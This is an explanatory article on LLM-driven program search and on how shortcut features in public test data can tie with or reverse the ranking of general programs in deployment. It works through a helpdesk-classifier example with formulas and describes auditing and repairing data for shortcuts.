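# Public and private test sets in automated program search: how shortcut features reverse rankings

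## Program search and the data that score it

In automated program search, a computer generates many versions of a program, runs each on test data, and builds further versions from those that score well. The method descends from genetic programming, which creates new programs by randomly altering and recombining existing ones. In recent systems, a large language model (LLM) makes the alterations. Engineers now use these searches on data-centre schedulers, demand forecasts and chip software.

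A program's score depends on the test data, and some property of the inputs may match the right answer every time only because of how the data were collected. A program that uses this property scores as well on those data as a program that solves the task, but does worse where the match fails. This is called a ranking reversal, in which program A beats or ties program B on one data set and loses to it on another.

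### The search loop

A user starts with a seed program, which may be crude, and an evaluator (the code and data that score every later program). The search then repeats four steps.

1. It picks one or more stored programs, mostly high-scoring ones, and an LLM or a mutation rule turns them into a new program, the candidate program.
2. The evaluator runs the candidate program on a set of inputs and condenses the results into a score, often a plain average.
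3. A selection rule stores the candidate program or drops it. Programs that crash, overrun their time limit or return invalid answers usually go at once.
4. The updated store supplies the material for the next proposal, so every score influences what comes after it.

A mutation rule is a mechanical edit, such as changing a constant or swapping two pieces of code. People had to write these rules by hand for each kind of problem, and good ones were hard to find. An LLM, trained on a great deal of human code, proposes edits that a programmer might try. The evaluator still selects among the resulting programs, and *MILP-Evo* (2026), a paper on searching for solver heuristics, treats this division of labour as the common pattern of the field. Even a sensible program survives only if it scores well on the evaluator's data.

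A run can consist of only 20 edits, as in *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods in combinatorial geometry. The LLM GPT-5.6 Sol made successive edits to a marked block of code, and the best program appeared at edit 7 for the three-dimensional problem and at edit 11 for the four-dimensional one. Both scored 0.745 against a target of 1.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, one of two Google DeepMind systems that set the pattern for searches with an LLM. FunSearch evolves a single function inside a fixed skeleton that a person writes. One of its tasks was online bin packing, where each item must go into a bin before the next arrives. The evolved function gives every bin a priority, and the skeleton puts the item into the bin with the highest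 priority.

To build a prompt, FunSearch takes two stored programs, orders them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the empty header of version 2 for the LLM to complete. It groups programs that have identical scores on every input into clusters, and draws cluster *i*, with score *s_i*, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where T is a temperature. A lead of one T makes a cluster about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next prompt. Within a cluster FunSearch favours shorter programs. That is a sensible taste in mathematics, but a program that reads an accidental property of the data may need only one line, and if it matches a longer program on every input, the preference for brevity works in its favour.

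FunSearch divides its stored programs into separate subpopulations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Runs used about a million LLM samples. FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any previously known, but only 4 of 140 attempts found a set of this size.

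Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented AlphaEvolve as the successor to FunSearch. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needs thousands of LLM samples, whereas FunSearch used millions, and its evaluations can last hours. The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, and the LLM responds by replacing specific parts of the code. To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and run harder ones only on promising programs. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, down from the previous record of 49.

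The score is enough to establish results of this sort, because anyone can check that the 512 vectors satisfy the condition, and the set never has to perform on other data. Some practical contests work the same way. Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, ran FunSearch on Hash Code, a former Google contest that published its inputs and judged teams on those inputs alone, so the task was to fit them as tightly as possible. The score is no longer enough when a program must go on to work on inputs that the evaluator never contained.

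Much of today's use is of that kind. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists compiler and scheduling heuristics (rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly) and GPU kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Its announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), quotes figures supplied by two customers. The retailer Coolblue says that 200 iterations cut the error of its demand forecast by more than 5%, and the payments company Klarna says that a search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs doubled the throughput of a machine-learning pipeline. Bug fixing has come within reach too, and *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes repair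 across a whole code repository as routine for coding agents, which are LLMs that can open files and run commands.

### Four kinds of data

Suppose a company wants a program that marks incoming support messages as urgent or routine. The company exports 2,000 old messages from its helpdesk, each already labeled by staff, and splits them at random.

- The public set, 1,000 messages, belongs to the evaluator. Each candidate program's score is the share of these messages that it labels correctly, and these scores guide the search.
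- The selection set, 500 messages, stays out of the search. At the end the company has perhaps twenty strong candidate programs, scores each of them once on this set and takes the best.
- The private set is the remaining 500 messages. Neither the search nor the final choice uses them, and the company keeps them to test the one program it has chosen.
- Deployment data are the messages that arrive once the program is in service. They may differ in kind from everything in the export.

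A test set is "public" here if the search uses its scores, whether or not the search can read the messages and labels. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a paper on search with LLM agents, notes that evaluators commonly hide their test instances from the model. Hiding them has limited benefit, because the programs still come to fit the hidden messages if the search keeps every edit that raises the score.

Published searches use similar arrangements. To improve the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, Novikov and colleagues scored candidate programs in a simulator fed with historical workloads. They tested the resulting heuristic on recent workloads that the search had not used, then rolled it out and measured the live fleet, where it recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average. For a heuristic that tunes a matrix-multiplication kernel, the same team collected real input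 shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search and kept half for testing. Testing on the second half shows whether the heuristic is tuned too closely to the shapes used in the search, but not how well it will work on shapes that users start to need later.

A test set can also differ from the public set on purpose. FunSearch evolved its bin-packing heuristic on generated instances with as many items as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard collections, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested it on all four. On OR1 it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit, a common rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. On OR4, whose instances have many more items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The heuristic's lead was larger on these instances than on ones the size of those used in the search, so a change of data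 does not necessarily hurt the program that the search selected.

### Three ways a public score misleads

Chance is the simplest reason a program's score can differ from its true accuracy. A program that would label 80% of all such messages correctly will usually score between about 72% and 88% on a random sample of 100, and between about 77.5% and 82.5% on a sample of 1,000. Two programs one point apart on the public set may therefore be equally good, or the lower-scoring one may be better.

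Adaptive overfitting occurs when a candidate's score is inflated because the search used earlier scores on the same data to shape or select candidates. Suppose eleven of the thirteen public messages that mention a Tuesday happen to be urgent. A candidate program that treats the word as a sign of urgency gains a few correct answers, so the search keeps it, and programs derived from it inherit the rule. After thousands of candidates, the winner may contain dozens of such rules, all useless on new messages.

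Searches do produce winners that disappoint on held-back data. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored programs that four search systems had evolved for AtCoder programming contests, using the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 although its public score had risen. *EliteTable* (2026), which searches for programs that control simulated machines, scored its winners on held-out episodes only after each search had ended. On Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, the median change was negative. The held-back data revealed a problem in both cases, but neither result shows whether the cause was bad luck or adaptation.

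A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer on the public set but not reliably in deployment. Suppose the helpdesk staff used to move urgent messages into a separate queue, which gave them new ticket numbers beginning with 9. In the export, every urgent message has such a number and no routine message does, so a program that checks only the first digit labels the whole public set correctly. In deployment, messages reach the program before anyone has sorted them. None has a number beginning with 9, so the program marks them all as routine, including the urgent ones. The rule fails because of a distribution shift, a difference between the population that the evaluation data came from and the one that the program is used on in deployment.

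Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give a formula that separates these effects. Let L(S) be a program's error rate on the original test set S, and L(D) its error rate on the whole population D behind that set. Let S′ and D′ be a new test set and the population behind it. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

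L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, which grows when people or programs adapt to S and also includes the sampling error of S. L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, and L(D′) − L(S′) is the sampling error of the new set.

Recht and colleagues applied this to image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. They rebuilt the test sets of two widely used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain at most about one point of the ImageNet drop, because the new test set had 10,000 pictures. Adaptation was also an unlikely cause, since later models had more opportunity to adapt but lost less accuracy than earlier ones. The remaining explanation was the distribution gap, meaning that the new pictures were slightly harder.

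Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The leader on ImageNet fell to third place, but it was level with the new leader at 72.2%. Distribution shift can lower all scores by similar amounts without reversing a ranking. A reversal requires that the programs depend to different degrees on whatever has changed. If the ticket numbers change, for example, a program that relies entirely on them is affected, while one that reads only the message is not. These classifiers showed little adaptation, but a program search may show more, because it consults the same scores thousands of times in one run, whereas researchers built the classifiers over a decade.

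In the company's case, S is the public set and S′ is the private set. Both are random parts of one export, so D and D′ are the same population and the distribution gap is zero for every program. The public and private scores can therefore differ only because of chance or adaptive overfitting. A private set from the same source can expose a lucky score or the Tuesday rule, but not the ticket-number rule, because the private messages have the same ticket numbers and the program labels all 500 correctly.

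The same limit applies when a computer generates new inputs for the test. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) freezes its chosen program for the lasso, a standard regression problem, and runs it five more times on newly generated inputs. This protects well against a program that fits particular inputs, but not against one that relies on a regularity the generator puts into every input. A larger private set doesn't help either. With 50,000 private messages from the old export, the company would know the program's accuracy on that export very precisely, but would still know nothing about how it handles a message that nobody has sorted yet.

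## How a perfect shortcut creates a tie and then a reversal

In the helpdesk example, the ticket-number shortcut s is "urgent" if the number begins with 9 and "routine" otherwise. It matches the label on every public message, but on only a fraction r of messages in deployment. If nobody has sorted the incoming messages, s is always "routine", so r is the share of messages that are routine, which we assume is 0.6.

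Suppose also that the search has produced two candidate programs. G (for general rule) rates the message's urgency from its text. S (for shortcut) returns s without using the text.

### The tie

If G is exact, it labels every message correctly, sorted or unsorted. G and S then both score 1.000 on the public set and on any other messages from the same export. More messages from that export could separate two programs with slightly different accuracy, but they can't separate G and S. A single urgent message that nobody has sorted would separate them, because G labels it urgent and S labels it routine.

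Something other than the score has to decide between S and G, and it will usually favour S. FunSearch's preference for short programs would select S. A preference for fast programs would too, since S looks at one character while G reads the whole message. Without a tie-break, the search may keep whichever program it finds first, and a one-line program is easier to find by chance. If the search accepts only strict improvements, it would never replace S with G, because no program can score above 1.000.

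*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In its example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all solve this task. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

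A test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Pictures with random object sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule, but a network that uses position could still pass. Which rule is right also depends on what people want. Shape and position work equally well on the training pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network could not have inferred from them which rule was intended. They add that much larger data sets still contain systematic biases, so more data does not eliminate shortcuts.

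D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a broader version of the tie in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A machine-learning pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training population. Which one it returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, but the predictors may behave very differently on data from other populations.

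One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate, but not β or D individually. The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 10 and when β = 1.3 and D = 1. Yet in the model, the ten-day disease peaks with about 40% of the population infectious at once, and the one-day disease with about 3%. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, however precise those counts are.

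D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in real genetic data. They used the UK Biobank, a large health database, to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure. Genetic variants often occur together in clusters, so each predictor could use a different variant to represent each cluster. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A small lead on the British data therefore barely helped predict which predictor would do better on the other group.

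*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that simple classifiers can learn to rely on features that match the label only in the training data, even on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. These classifiers learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps. A program search works differently, but it also has to choose among programs that fit equally well, and its way of breaking ties may be no better at picking the right one.

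In all these cases a good rule can also reach the top score, but the pipeline fails to pick it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where the good rule scores worse because the shortcut contains information that the proper features lack. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks around lesions doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, so a network that ignores the ink loses some accuracy on the old pictures. The ink would be missing in deployment, because the network's diagnosis would be part of the doctors' decision.

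### When the general rule makes mistakes

The helpdesk has a structural problem of this sort as soon as G is imperfect. Suppose G finds 70% of messages clear and labels 98% of them correctly, but is right on only 78% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.686 + 0.234 = 0.920

A mixed program, M, follows G on the clear messages and returns s on the others. Because s is always right on the public set, M scores 0.686 + 0.3 = 0.986 there.

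Of the 1,000 public messages, S labels all 1,000 correctly, M labels 986 and G labels 920. The tie is gone, and selecting by score now moves the search away from G. An edit that turns G into M gains 66 messages, and one that turns M into S gains another 14. A larger public set from the same export would still show these gains, because they hold across the whole export.

In deployment, suppose that G is as accurate as before on both clear and unclear messages, and that s matches the label equally often on both. The three accuracies are then

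S = r

M = 0.686 + 0.3r

G = 0.920

At r = 0.6, G scores 0.920, M scores 0.866 and S scores 0.600, the reverse of their order on the public test set. S loses 40 points and M only 12, because M uses the ticket number for fewer than a third of the messages.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a measured case of the same kind in models that find buses and trucks in pictures. The experiment varied how strongly a vehicle's colour was linked to its category. When the strength of this link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the truck score on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

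The helpdesk formulas also give the values of r at which two programs change places.

- S and M are equal when r = 0.686 + 0.3r, so 0.7r = 0.686 and r = 0.98.
- S and G are equal when r = 0.92.
- M and G are equal when 0.686 + 0.3r = 0.920, so 0.3r = 0.234 and r = 0.78.

Each of these values is G's accuracy on the messages that the two programs handle differently. M and G differ only on the unclear messages, where G is right 78% of the time, so M does better if s is right more often than that. S and M differ only on the clear messages, where G is right 98% of the time, so s must be right at least that often for S to match M.

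The value of r is between 0.6 and 1 if staff still sort some of the messages before the program sees them. If they sort a share q of the messages, s is right on all of those and on 60% of the rest, so r = 0.6 + 0.4q.

| Share sorted first | r | S | M | G | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.920 | S, M, G |
| 87.5% | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.920 | M, S, G |
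| 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.941 | 0.920 | M, G, S |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.866 | 0.920 | G, M, S |

The full reversal appears only below r = 0.78, when staff sort fewer than 45% of the messages first. Between 0.78 and 0.98, M is the best of the three. Using a shortcut can therefore be sensible if it is more reliable in deployment than whatever it replaces. The company can't tell from the export whether it is, because r is 1 there.

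Even the right value of r, which is an average over all messages, may not be enough to compare M with G. Suppose that nobody sorts the messages and 60% are routine overall, but that 90% of the unclear ones are routine, perhaps because customers with urgent problems tend to write plainly. S still scores 0.600. M now scores 0.686 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.956 and beats G, because it uses s only on the unclear messages, where s is usually right. The company therefore needs to know how often s is right on the unclear messages.

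### How large a shift a reversal needs

There is a general limit on how much the difference between two programs' scores can change. Group the inputs into kinds, and let P(k) and Q(k) be the shares of kind k in the public and the deployment data. The total variation distance between the two is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k |P(k) − Q(k)|

This is the smallest share of the public data that would have to change kind to give the deployment mix. It is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no kind in common. Let d(k) be program A's average score minus program B's on inputs of kind k, and suppose that d(k) is the same in public data and in deployment. Then

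|Σ_k P(k)d(k) − Σ_k Q(k)d(k)| ≤ (max d − min d) × TV(P, Q)

The left side is the change in A's overall lead. We can turn the public mix into the deployment mix by moving inputs from one kind to another, and the distance is the total share of inputs that has to move. Moving 1% of the inputs changes the lead by at most 1% of the range of d, so the total change is at most the distance times that range.

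S and G can be compared using only two kinds of message, those where s is right and those where it is wrong. Their shares are 1 and 0 in the public data, and 0.6 and 0.4 in deployment, so the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Where s is right, S scores 1 and G scores 0.92, so S leads by 0.08. Where s is wrong, S scores 0 and trails by 0.92. The range is 0.08 + 0.92 = 1, so the limit on the change in S's lead is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The lead changes by exactly that much, from +0.08 to −0.32. The two programs tie at a distance of 0.08, where r is again 0.92.

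The change is often much smaller than the limit. M's lead over G falls from +0.066 to −0.054, a change of 0.12, while the limit is again 0.4. Most of the shift affects clear messages, which M and G answer identically.

A company that has only the public data does not know the range, because it has never seen a message where s is wrong. If scores run from 0 to 1, the range can't exceed 2, so a reversal requires a distance greater than half of the public lead. A lead of 0.50 is safe unless more than a quarter of the data changes kind, but a lead of 0.08 may disappear after a shift of just over 4%. A tie has no such margin, so when G is exact, any share of messages where s is wrong puts G ahead.

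The limit depends on how one groups the inputs. If every message is its own kind, the old and new messages have no kinds in common, the distance is 1, and the limit is useless. If the kinds are too broad, one such as "billing questions" may contain only sorted messages in the export and only unsorted ones in deployment. The share of billing questions could then stay the same while S's accuracy on them drops sharply, which breaks the assumption that d(k) is constant.

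The limit also assumes that both programs face the same deployment data. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) studies interactive systems where this assumption fails because people change what they ask after seeing the answers. Her example compares an old and a new model that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the old model succeeds on 30% of difficult requests and the new one on 70%. The new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. In the second round, eight out of nine requests to the new model are difficult, compared with one in nine for the old. The better model therefore looks worse in live use, succeeding on 72.2% of its requests compared with 83.3% for the old model.

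Li splits the difference between the models' scores in live use into two parts. The performance effect is the difference when both models answer the old model's requests. The composition effect is the change in the new model's score when it moves from those requests to its own. The ranking reverses if the composition effect has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. Li proves that the comparison on the old model's requests and the comparison in live use favour the same model if the performance effect is at least as large as the product of the total variation distance between the two sets of requests and the range of the new model's success rate across kinds of request. Only the new model's range matters, because the old model faces its own requests in both comparisons.

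In the second round of the email example, the performance effect is 0.4 × 1/9, or about 0.044. The distance is 7/9 and the new model's range is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so their product is about 0.156. The condition does not hold, and the ranking reverses. The same could happen at the helpdesk if customers learn which words make a program treat a message as urgent.

### When public and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions

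Large comparisons of trained models at first suggested that such reversals were rare. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of models on data like their training data (in-distribution data) and on shifted data. The tests included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy on the two kinds of data was strongly correlated, much as Recht and colleagues had found with their rebuilt test sets. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

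Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked again at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each of ten image networks with different random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted data. The differences were small but became obvious when the team added a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. Four of five other data sets also had inverse patterns, to varying degrees.

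Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes. They also criticise studies that discard every model whose in-distribution accuracy is below the maximum, since these can never find a model that trades some of that accuracy for better results elsewhere. A program search applies the same filter if it keeps only the programs with the top public scores. It then drops G without testing how G would perform in deployment.

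Teney and colleagues also proved that the trade-off can occur in a simple linear model. Adding a spurious feature lowers error on in-distribution data and raises it on shifted data, if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough. Going from G to M has the same effect in the helpdesk example.

A shortcut alone may not be enough to produce this pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, and deliberately made some of the labels wrong. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label. The correlation between the two accuracies was negative only for models that had fitted noisy labels perfectly. It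 stayed positive when the labels were clean or when training ended before the model had memorised the noise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger data sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

These results fit the difference between an exact and an imperfect G. If G is exact, the shortcut can't improve on its public score, and the two programs tie. The shortcut can score higher only if G gets some public items wrong, as it must when some labels are wrong. The linear model of Teney and colleagues also has random noise in its answers. Both papers study trained models, though, and a program search may respond to noise differently. A short program has little room to memorise individual labels, while one with hundreds of lines has plenty.

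A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a large group of inputs on which the ranking of models reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched for such groups automatically. For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on images from a new source was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They found comparable subsets covering about half of a collection of online comments, but only 6% of PACS, a set of object pictures in different artistic styles.

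The negative correlation could be partly an artefact, because the method searches for images that produce it. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and tested it on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The subsets do not show how often a real deployment would consist mostly of such cases, but the model with the best average would serve a hospital badly if its patients resembled them.

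The helpdesk scores can be misleading in the same way. If staff sort seven of every eight messages, S scores 0.950 overall and G scores 0.920. On the unsorted messages, S scores 0.600 and G still scores 0.920.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many robustness tests have this weakness. A test that reliably measures how much models depend on a shortcut should not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, yet most leading benchmarks do. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the misleading correlations reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough. Here, r must be below 0.92 for G to rank above S, and below 0.78 for G to rank above M. A shifted test set with r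 = 0.85 would therefore rank G above S but still below M.

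## Checking the public data for shortcuts before the search

A shifted test set helps only if it shifts the right property, so the company first has to find out which properties of its data match the labels. Before the search begins, it can list the properties, score a very short program for each, and then change any suspicious property without changing the correct answer.

### Listing what a candidate program can read

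The list should cover everything that reaches a candidate program, even if no one expects the program to use it. At the helpdesk, that includes the message text, ticket number, arrival time and every other field in the export. It also includes properties of the file, such as row order, the file name, message lengths and which fields are empty. If the export lists messages by ticket number, all the urgent ones come last, so row order is as good a clue as the ticket number.

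A program may also be able to read the number of inputs, the time limit or the random seed from the evaluator, and to count how often the evaluator has called it. These belong on the list, as does the task description, since some descriptions disclose the private test.

The order of a problem's parts can be a clue to the answer even when it has no meaning in the problem. Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a clue into one of the data sets in *Distribution-Aware Programming*. The task, MaxSAT, is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. The order of the clauses does not affect the answer, but in this data set the last clause reveals a few key values, and the remaining variables copy or reverse them according to a hidden rule.

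### Scoring one property at a time

For each property, the company writes the simplest program that uses only that property. If the property has a few possible values, the program returns the most common label for each value. If it is a number, the program uses a threshold. The company should fit these rules on half of the public set and score them on the other half. Otherwise, a program that stores every ticket number with its label would get a perfect score, although it cannot predict the labels of new tickets.

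Suppose 600 of the 1,000 public messages are routine and 400 are urgent, and the scores on the second half are as follows.

| Property | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always "routine" | 0.600 |
| Hour of arrival | Urgent before 9 a.m. | 0.612 |
| Message length | Urgent if under 200 characters | 0.684 |
| Row order | Urgent in the last 40% of rows | 1.000 |
| Ticket number | Urgent if the first digit is 9 | 1.000 |

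The hour rule gains only six messages out of 500, which could easily be luck. The length rule gains 42, but people with urgent problems may write shorter messages. The last two scores are the worrying ones, because neither a row's position nor a ticket number can make a message urgent. A near-perfect score from a property that should not matter usually comes from how people collected the data.

This audit can miss a shortcut that depends on two properties at once. A small decision tree trained on every property except the message text will find many of these combinations. The more rules the company tries, the more of them will do well by luck, so it should retest the best ones on messages it has not used in the audit.

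### Changing the property and keeping the answer

A high score shows that a property matches the labels, but not that the search will produce programs that use it. To check whether it does, the company can run a short trial search, change the property in the public set, and score the programs from the trial again.

If the existing ticket numbers are shuffled among the 1,000 messages, the drop in each program's score shows how much it depends on the number. After shuffling, about 160 of the 400 urgent messages have a number beginning with 9, and about 360 of the 600 routine ones do not, so the shortcut is right on about 520 messages. S, which uses only the number, falls from 1.000 to about 0.520. M, which uses the number on unclear messages, falls from 0.986 to about 0.842. G, which reads only the text, stays at 0.920 and now has the highest score.

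The same test works for row order, file names and any other arbitrary label. Wording is harder to test, because an edit that removes a suspicious word may also change how urgent the message is.

### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for suspicious patterns and the edits that test them, for trained text classifiers. An earlier automatic method, described in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023), compares a model's behaviour on ordinary data with its behaviour on data from a different distribution. UNMASK doesn't need a second data set, so it is more useful to a company that has only one export. It works in four steps.

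1. The LLM GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of Python that is true or false for any input, such as "the two sentences share more than two words". A second LLM, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against its results on the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines.
2. UNMASK runs every pattern on 5,000 labeled examples. It keeps a pattern if it is statistically associated with a label on 70% of them and again on the other 30%, after a correction for the number of tests. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present. UNMASK then keeps the ten best patterns.
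3. It looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier gives these the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should leave the right answer unchanged. The line of Python confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

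Ravuru and Srivastava first tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after UNMASK removed duplicates and faulty code. The top ten included word overlap, which suggests implication, and negation, which suggests contradiction. Researchers already knew of both shortcuts. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability for "implies" by 11 to 15 points.

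The pattern with the strongest association was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. Pairs with this pattern had ten times the odds of being contradictions, but neither classifier met the test's threshold for relying on it. The classifiers may not use the pattern, or the test may have missed that they do, since it had only 27 edited pairs and would often have missed an effect of the size observed.

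In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, but UNMASK found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test across two data sets. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words are part of what the task measures. The classifiers may still rely on these words, however. An edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other positive words, so the prediction of a classifier that only counts positive words might hardly change.

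The patterns can also help repair a classifier. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the ten to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study with hand-labeled groups reached 70.1% on the worst combination. A simpler search for suspicious single words found only insults, and its groups gave 64.8%. But with a different retraining method, the single words did better than UNMASK's patterns.

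A full run on MNLI costs less than $10 in LLM fees, but UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. An edit can also change more than the pattern, and a person who checked 100 accepted edits found that six had changed the right answer. UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

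A more serious problem for this purpose is that the default settings would discard a perfect shortcut. UNMASK drops any pattern found in more than 90% of the examples with its label, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. Every urgent message has a ticket number that begins with 9, so the filter would remove that pattern. Even without the filter, step 3 would fail because no routine message has such a number. A company that adapts UNMASK should turn the filter off, have a person look at the patterns it would have removed, and go straight from step 2 to the edits.

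### Repairing the data

A table of feature against label shows which repairs are possible. For the public set it is

| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Number begins with 9 | 400 | 0 |
| Any other number | 0 | 600 |

A common way to correct unbalanced data is to give the rarer combinations more weight in the score. If the four cells held 390, 10, 10 and 590 messages, the company could weight each cell as if it held 250, and the shortcut would then score 0.5. However, 20 messages would carry half the weight, so the score would be about as noisy as one from 78 equally weighted messages.

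With a perfect match, reweighting does nothing. The shortcut is right on every message, so its weighted accuracy is

Σ w_i × 1 / Σ w_i = 1

for any choice of weights w_i. The messages that would expose it belong in the two empty cells, and no weight can turn zero messages into some. Dropping messages until the labels balance has the same limitation. The company has to collect or make new ones.

The company could collect messages before staff sort them and have someone label them. Suppose it adds n messages on which the shortcut is wrong, with the usual mix of clear and unclear text. S then scores 1000/(1000 + n), which falls below G's 0.920 once n reaches 87. G doesn't pass M until n = 283. If the company adds only unclear messages, 103 are enough to put G ahead of both, but the average score is then a less reliable measure of accuracy in deployment. Reporting a score for each of the four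 cells keeps the check for shortcuts separate from the estimate of accuracy.

Difficult examples can also help an LLM write better programs. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi Babaahmadi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM examples of inputs on which a heuristic did badly, explained why it did badly, and let the LLM write specialised rules for different kinds of input. The resulting heuristics did about 28 times better in the worst case than those from FunSearch. This improvement came from the whole method, so the difficult examples may account for only part of it.

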